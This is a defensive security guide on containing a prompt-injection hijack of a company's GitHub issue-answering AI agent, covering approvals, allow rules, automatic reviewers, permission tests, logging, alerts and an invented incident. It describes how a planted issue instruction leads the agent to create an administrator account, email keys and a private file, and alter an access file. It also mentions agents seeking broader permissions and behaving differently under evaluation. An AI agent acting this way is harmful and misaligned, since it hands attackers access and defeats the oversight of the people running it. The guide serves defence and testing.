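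The harness should fill in these entries from the actual call. A hijacked agent could describe a harmful action as routine, so its explanation shouldn't replace them. The approval should apply only to the call on the screen, and any change to its text or target should require a new approval. As BodySnatcher showed, the approver also has to answer through a route that the attacker can't use.

Frequent requests make careful review unlikely. Suppose the agent handles 20 issues a day and asks permission for 30 calls on each. That is 600 requests a day, or 100 minutes of review at 10 seconds each. If one request in 10,000 is hostile, the approver will see one about every 17 days. Someone who approves everything will be right 99.99% of the time and will have little reason to read the next request closely. If the agent asks only before giving security advice, perhaps twice a week, the same person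 can read each comment in full.

The company should therefore remove unnecessary permissions, refuse clearly harmful actions and run routine ones in the sandbox before it asks for any approvals. If an action needs approval many times a day, the company probably needs a better rule for it.

### An allow rule permits more than the action on screen

Harness makers also try to reduce the number of requests, and allow rules are one of their methods. Yang and colleagues describe the effect with sets. Let *S* be the actions that the sandbox permits without asking, *P* the saved rules, and ⟦*π*⟧ all the actions that a rule *π* matches. The agent can then do the following without approval:

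*A*(*P*) = *S* ∪ ⋃ ⟦*π*⟧, taken over every *π* in *P*

Saving a new rule *π* changes this to:

*A*(*P* ∪ {*π*}) = *A*(*P*) ∪ ⟦*π*⟧

When the developer approves a rule *π*, the agent may run every command in ⟦*π*⟧, although the developer saw only one of them. Suppose the agent asks to download a page of public documentation with curl, and the developer allows every command that begins with curl. That rule also permits uploading a private file. It stays in force after the task ends, when the agent may be reading far less trustworthy content.

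Yang and colleagues also found that planted content can lead coding agents to request broader permissions than the task needs. A plausible request for a reusable rule therefore deserves more suspicion than a request to run one command. According to Anthropic figures cited by Yang and colleagues, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually configured such a rule for shell commands as of June 2026.

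Each approval should normally cover a single use of an action. If developers need a standing rule, it should match an exact command or a short list of arguments, and expire with the session. An unattended agent shouldn't be able to add rules. A company can also set a fixed limit on the agent's permissions before it reads any outside text, as a system called CapScope does. Then, even if a developer later approves a rule that is too broad, the agent can't exceed that limit.

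SEAgent's "Always allow this pattern" option needs the same care, because choosing it saves a permanent exception that takes priority over SEAgent's more general rules.

### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer is a model or classifier that judges actions in place of a person. It can check every call without getting tired, and it can look for mismatches between the user's request and the proposed action that a fixed rule may not cover. It could well be an improvement for a developer who would otherwise approve everything.

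But an attacker may be able to fool the reviewer too. Ji and colleagues point to earlier research in which planted text compromised the defending model as well as the agent. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, three classifiers that looked for planted instructions missed many attacks and raised many false alarms. An automatic reviewer can also break down. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, errors in the judging model left 12 of 80 runs without a valid result.

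The company can reduce these risks by showing the reviewer only the user's request and the proposed call. Progent limits its model to these when the model decides whether the rules might need changing, and adds the tool's output only afterwards. This works less well for the issue agent, because the stranger's issue is effectively the request, and a proposed comment may contain planted text.

An automatic reviewer should therefore be able to refuse an action or pass it to a person, but not to override the sandbox or a fixed rule. If the reviewer fails or gives no answer, the harness should refuse the action.

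### Sorting the issue agent's actions

| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue and the public code | Allowed | The task needs it, and the material is already public |
| Run tests in the sandbox without network access | Allowed | The temporary machine limits any damage |
| Post one ordinary comment on the issue that started the job | Allowed after the writing job's checks | This is the agent's job, and asking about every comment would weaken review |
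| Post a comment that gives security advice | Approved each time | It is rare, and wrong advice could harm users |
| Close the issue or edit its text | Approved each time | It is seldom necessary, and a hijacked agent could hide a real report |
| Read a private repository | Always refused | A public reply shouldn't depend on private data |
| Change code or build files | Always refused | Answering an issue doesn't require it, and a build job could run the change with more privileges |
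| Send email by any route other than GitHub's own notifications | Always refused | Replies go in the issue |
| Create an account, assign a role, or issue or reset a credential | Always refused | The resulting access could outlast the job |
| Connect to an unlisted network address | Always refused | The agent could send data out or download harmful software |
| Save an allow rule or change the sandbox | Always refused | A hijacked agent could remove its own limits |

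## Test the limits, detect a hijack and revoke access

The invented company has narrowed its issue agent's credentials, put the agent in a sandbox and decided which actions to allow. Any of these limits could fail if a policy contains a mistake or the inventory missed a credential. The company should test them before relying on them, and prepare for a hijack that gets past them.

### Test the permissions without the model

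In a permission test, a tester uses the agent's identity to attempt each forbidden action. No model takes part, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent reads. The tester works in a test environment with the same policies as the real one. The targets should be things nobody needs, such as an empty private repository and an outside mailbox that the company owns.

A refusal can be misleading, because the token may have expired or the tester may have misspelt the repository's name. Three attempts rule this out:

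1. Use the agent's identity for something it may do, such as commenting on a test issue. This should succeed, which shows that the credential works.
2. Use the same identity for the forbidden action. This should fail.
3. Repeat the forbidden action on the same target as a test administrator. This should succeed, which shows that the request was valid. The tester then undoes it.

The third attempt also leaves a log entry that the company can use to write an alert. Products name these events differently, so this entry is more reliable than a list of event names from an old guide.

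The test sheet below is for the issue agent's new credentials. The tester should go through it twice, once with the reading job's token and once with the writing job's.

| Attempt | Expected refusal | Record to find |
|---|---|---|
| Create a cloud user | The sandbox blocks the connection. Outside the sandbox, the cloud rejects the request because it carries no valid credential | A blocked destination in the sandbox's network log. The cloud's log may show nothing |
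| Make a test user an administrator | The same | The same |
| Email an outside address | The harness has no mail tool, and the mail provider rejects the old mailbox credential | A rejected call in the harness's transcript, a failed sign-in at the provider and no outgoing message |
| Read a private repository | The repository host reports that the repository is missing or off limits | A failed request in the job's record. The host's log may leave out refused reads |
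| Change a workflow file | The repository host rejects the push, because neither token can write to code | A failed push in the job's record and no new commit in the history |

The first two refusals show only that the agent has no cloud credential. If the company has a cloud-wide policy that denies account administration, the tester should repeat both attempts with a test role given deliberately broad permissions. The cloud should still refuse, and its log should now record the role and the denied action.

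Some services don't log refused requests, so the tester should also check that the user doesn't exist and that the email never arrived.

The company also needs to know how quickly it can withdraw a permission. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, describes a support agent that keeps relying on old permission decisions after an attacker compromises one of its components. A tester can check for this by starting a session, removing a permission and timing how long the system still allows the action. A hijacked agent could keep taking that action for the same length of time after the company removes the permission.

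A pass shows that the system refused to let this identity take this action, regardless of what a model might have proposed. The test doesn't cover other credentials the agent could find, or indirect routes such as a file that a deployment system applies later. A pass also doesn't show that the system will refuse the action under later policies, so the company should repeat the test after every change.

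### Plant marked instructions to test the agent

A marked-instruction test runs the whole agent on test documents that contain harmless instructions its user never gave. Each instruction asks the agent to put a unique random code somewhere visible, such as in a comment. If a code appears there, the tester knows that the agent obeyed the instruction and which document it came from.

The tester should test every place where strangers can write, including issues, comments and files in pull requests. Some tests should also include a request for a forbidden action, such as emailing an outside mailbox the company controls, because an agent that repeats a code word may still refuse to email a stranger. The tester should run these tests in a disposable environment. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards agency (NIST), the US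 National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, adds that companies should use AI systems as attackers only where the systems' out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems.

Passing this test is only weak evidence that the agent is safe. An agent that ignores all 100 instructions might still obey about 3% of similar ones, and a real attacker may write better ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, so an obviously artificial issue could make an agent look safer than it is. A failure is stronger evidence, because it proves that planted text can reach the agent by that route and influence it.

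Suppose the tester tries the same forbidden action in both tests:

| | Agent ignored the instruction | Agent obeyed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| System refuses the action | Both protections worked this time | The limit worked, but the company should check what else a hijacked agent could do |
| System allows the action | Only the model's behaviour prevented harm, so remove the permission | A hijack could succeed, so don't deploy the agent |

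When the agent obeys, the security team can also check whether an alert arrived and how long it took.

### Record what the agent read as well as what it did

Because the issue agent has its own identity, its actions can be told apart from an employee's in the logs, but the logs don't show why it acted. In one example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker misuses a purchasing agent to approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the requests, which delays detection.

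The company should record six things for every action:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Job 4182, answering issue 733 |
| Material read | The text of issue 733 at 10:02, and two public code files |
| Tool call | Post a comment, with its full text |
| Identity | The issue agent's own account |
| Target | Issue 733 |
| Result | The writing job approved the comment and posted it |

The job number should also appear in the other systems' logs where they allow it, so that an investigator can connect an action to the text that prompted it. An action without a job number may be a person's legitimate work, but it could also come from someone using a stolen token.

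The company needs to save the issue's text because the stranger could edit it later. As with the inventory, the saved copy should leave out passwords and keys.

An agent with root access could change a transcript stored on its own machine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, advises relying on the log of the system that received the request and treating what the agent reports about its actions as only a claim. This is sound advice, but a transcript is still the best record of what the agent read, so the harness should send it to separate storage as the job runs.

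The same article gives reasons to keep logs for a long time. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody noticed for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. A company that deletes its logs after 60 days would have none left to examine in either case.

### Events that deserve an immediate alert

| Event | Where to find the record |
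|---|---|
| Someone other than a named administrator or the provisioning service creates an account, assigns a role, or issues or resets a credential | Cloud log |
| A new privileged account signs in for the first time | Cloud sign-in records |
| Someone turns off logging or deletes logs | Cloud log |
| Someone adds a deploy key or changes a workflow, an access file or a branch rule | Repository audit log and the repository's history |
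| The agent emails an address that isn't on its list | Mail provider's message log |
| Someone adds a forwarding rule or deletes sent mail | Mailbox audit log |
| Any system refuses an action on the agent's forbidden list | Harness, sandbox or service log |
| Someone uses a decoy credential | Log of the service that issued it |

The cloud log on AWS is CloudTrail. GitHub organisations have an audit log, and Exchange Online has a message trace that lists each message's recipients.

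A decoy credential, or canary, is a key with no permissions that the company leaves where the agent shouldn't look. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any use should trigger an alert. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's summary of the US incident practices, the agencies recommend canaries to catch agents that have escaped their intended boundaries.

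Refused attempts are almost as useful. The issue agent never needs to create a user, so a single attempt to do so means the agent is hijacked, has made a mistake or is set up wrongly. The harness can pause the agent automatically before anyone works out which. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from a NIST workshop that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Pausing the issue agent by mistake would only delay some replies.

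### An invented incident

If the hijack happens before the company replaces the agent's old credentials, the agent still has the engineer's repository token, the mail tool and the build machine's shared cloud role.

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A stranger opens an issue, which starts a job | Repository log |
| 10:02 | The agent reads the planted instruction | Harness transcript |
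| 10:04 | The agent creates a cloud user called ci-helper | Cloud log, under the shared build role |
| 10:05 | It makes ci-helper an administrator and issues a key | Cloud log, which triggers an alert |
| 10:06 | It emails the key and a private configuration file to the stranger | Mail log |
| 10:08 | It edits an access file to give the stranger's own cloud account administrator rights at the next deployment, due at 18:00 | Repository history, under the engineer's name |
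| 10:11 | The stranger signs in as ci-helper | Cloud log |
| 10:13 | The stranger creates a user called backup-sync and issues a new key for an existing account called reports | Cloud log, under ci-helper |

The security engineer on duty opens the alert at 10:15.

| Time | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10:16 | Cancel the job and turn off its trigger | The stranger could start another job by opening a second issue |
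| 10:17 | Lock the stored logs against deletion, and disconnect the build machine without erasing it | An administrator account could delete the logs, and the machine holds evidence |
| 10:19 | Deny the build role all account administration, including in open sessions, and cancel the repository token and mail credential | The stranger may have copies of the machine's temporary keys |
| 10:22 | Disable ci-helper and its key, and end its sessions | This removes the stranger's administrator access |
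| 10:25 | Find everything ci-helper created, then disable backup-sync and the new reports key | The stranger could use either to get back in |
| 10:32 | Search for what backup-sync and the reports key did | They created no accounts, but the reports key downloaded files at 10:21 |
| 10:40 | Check the job's code changes and reverse the edit to the access file | The deployment system would otherwise apply it at 18:00 |
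| 10:50 | Repeat the whole search | It finds nothing new |

The engineer first removes the build role's power to create accounts, then disables ci-helper, and then disables backup-sync. In the opposite order, the stranger could replace each account as the engineer disabled it. Disabling accounts is better than deleting them at this stage, because investigators may still need to see their roles and keys.

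Locking the logs takes a minute here because the company already copies them to separate storage. If it would take much longer, the engineer should disable ci-helper first, since the stranger remains an administrator until that's done. If two people are available, one can save the evidence while the other cuts off access.

Other jobs use the same build role and would stop if it were disabled, so the engineer at first denies it only account administration. Saul (2026), who manages AWS's team for customer incidents, advises companies to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production. The company should also decide who may stop its builds, so the engineer doesn't have to find a manager at 10:17.

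#### Search until nothing new appears

The search works like the inventory, but it follows what each identity created instead of what it could read. Let *K*(*x*) be every account, role assignment and credential that *x* has created or changed since 10:00, including changes waiting for deployment. Start with *D*₀, the credentials the agent held:

*D*ₙ₊₁ = *D*ₙ ∪ ⋃ *K*(*x*), taken over every *x* in *D*ₙ

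The first round of the search adds ci-helper, its key and the pending administrator rights to the set. The second adds backup-sync and the new reports key, and the third adds nothing. An account that is still active can create another one just after the engineer checks it, so the engineer has to repeat the search once everything in the set is disabled.

This search doesn't find secrets that the attacker only read. The agent had root on the build machine, so the company should replace every credential stored there, including the staging database password. It should also replace every secret that ci-helper, backup-sync or the reports key could read. If the logs reliably record every read by those two accounts and the key, the company can replace only the secrets they opened.

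#### If the engineer cancels only the token

Suppose the engineer cancels only the agent's repository token at 10:19, sees its next request fail and closes the alert.

| Access | After cancelling only the token | After the full response |
|---|---|---|
| Repository token | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Build role's power to create accounts | Still works | Denied |
| ci-helper, with administrator rights | Active | Disabled |
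| backup-sync and the new reports key | Active | Disabled |
| Administrator rights for the stranger's own cloud account | Start at 18:00 | Removed before deployment |

Cancelling the repository token would barely affect the stranger, because the agent used the build role to create ci-helper and the stranger has had a separate key since 10:06. Cancelling the build role as well would still leave ci-helper active.

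### What the company cannot undo

The email at 10:06 has already reached the stranger's mail server. Disabling ci-helper's key makes the emailed copy useless, and the company can replace any passwords in the configuration file. But the stranger still has the rest of the file, and the company can't find out whether they copied it or passed it on. UT Austin's slides make the same point about coding agents, whose saved checkpoints can restore files but can't retrieve a key the agent has sent out.

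An administrator can delete a harmful message from the company's own mailboxes, but a colleague may already have acted on it. If the agent has sent customers a false invoice, someone should use the mail log to identify the recipients and contact them another way. The log may not contain the messages themselves, so the company should keep separate copies of what the agent sends. Otherwise it may not know what to warn people about.

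The files downloaded with the reports key are just as hard to recover. If they contain personal data, the company may have to notify the people affected or a regulator. Some deadlines are short, so it should ask a lawyer that day.

### Before turning the agent back on

US agencies advise organisations to rebuild from versions they have verified after an incident, according to The National Law Review's summary of the agencies' incident practices. Before restarting, the agencies say, organisations should check that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown all work. The agencies also suggest replaying the incident to see whether the stronger controls would have caught it.

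The example company should rebuild its machine, because an agent with root could have changed anything on it. The company can then repeat the test sheet and run the new agent on the saved issue in a test environment. The agent may ignore the planted instruction this time, so the permission tests matter more than whether the hijack happens again.

### What government guidance requires

None of the guidance described here places a legal duty on the invented company by itself.

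| Guidance | Status | Advice most relevant to a hijack |
|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance on agents, May 2026 | Recommended practices | Give each agent its own identity, log changes to privileges and test the response plan |
| US incident practices, October 2026 | Voluntary | Limit access, save evidence, revoke credentials and check containment before restarting |
| NIST's agent identity tenets, October 2026 | Design principles | Make agents traceable, and keep a record they can't alter |
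| NIST's token guidelines, September 2026 | Guidelines | Avoid exposing tokens to attackers |

The company's binding duties come from other sources, such as data protection law, contracts and rules on reporting incidents. The October practices include meeting any legal duty to report to CISA, but they don't create one. Sharing further details with NIST and the NSA is voluntary. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. That may not happen, but a company that ignores the practices should be able to explain why.

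The October practices call AI "super intelligence", as a September executive order requires US federal agencies to do. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. They count prompt injection as an instruction from an attacker, so a hijack on its own doesn't meet the definition. A hijack will usually meet NIST's older definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers unlawful threats to the confidentiality of information, so NIST's ordinary incident guidance applies.

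The TechRadar article criticises the October practices for leaving identity and tokens out of their list of layers to monitor. This is a serious gap for the invented company, because the creation of ci-helper appears most clearly in the cloud's log. The writer's company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the incident above supports the criticism.

NIST plans more specific guidance. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out its ten principles for AI agent identity and authorization. *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (Biometric Update) reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, and that it plans a practical guide. MeriTalk reports that NIST also intends to update its main incident-response guidance for AI and to examine how logging should change.

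The six agencies give the strictest advice, which is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Answering public issues probably qualifies if the agent has the new credentials, but not if it has the old ones.
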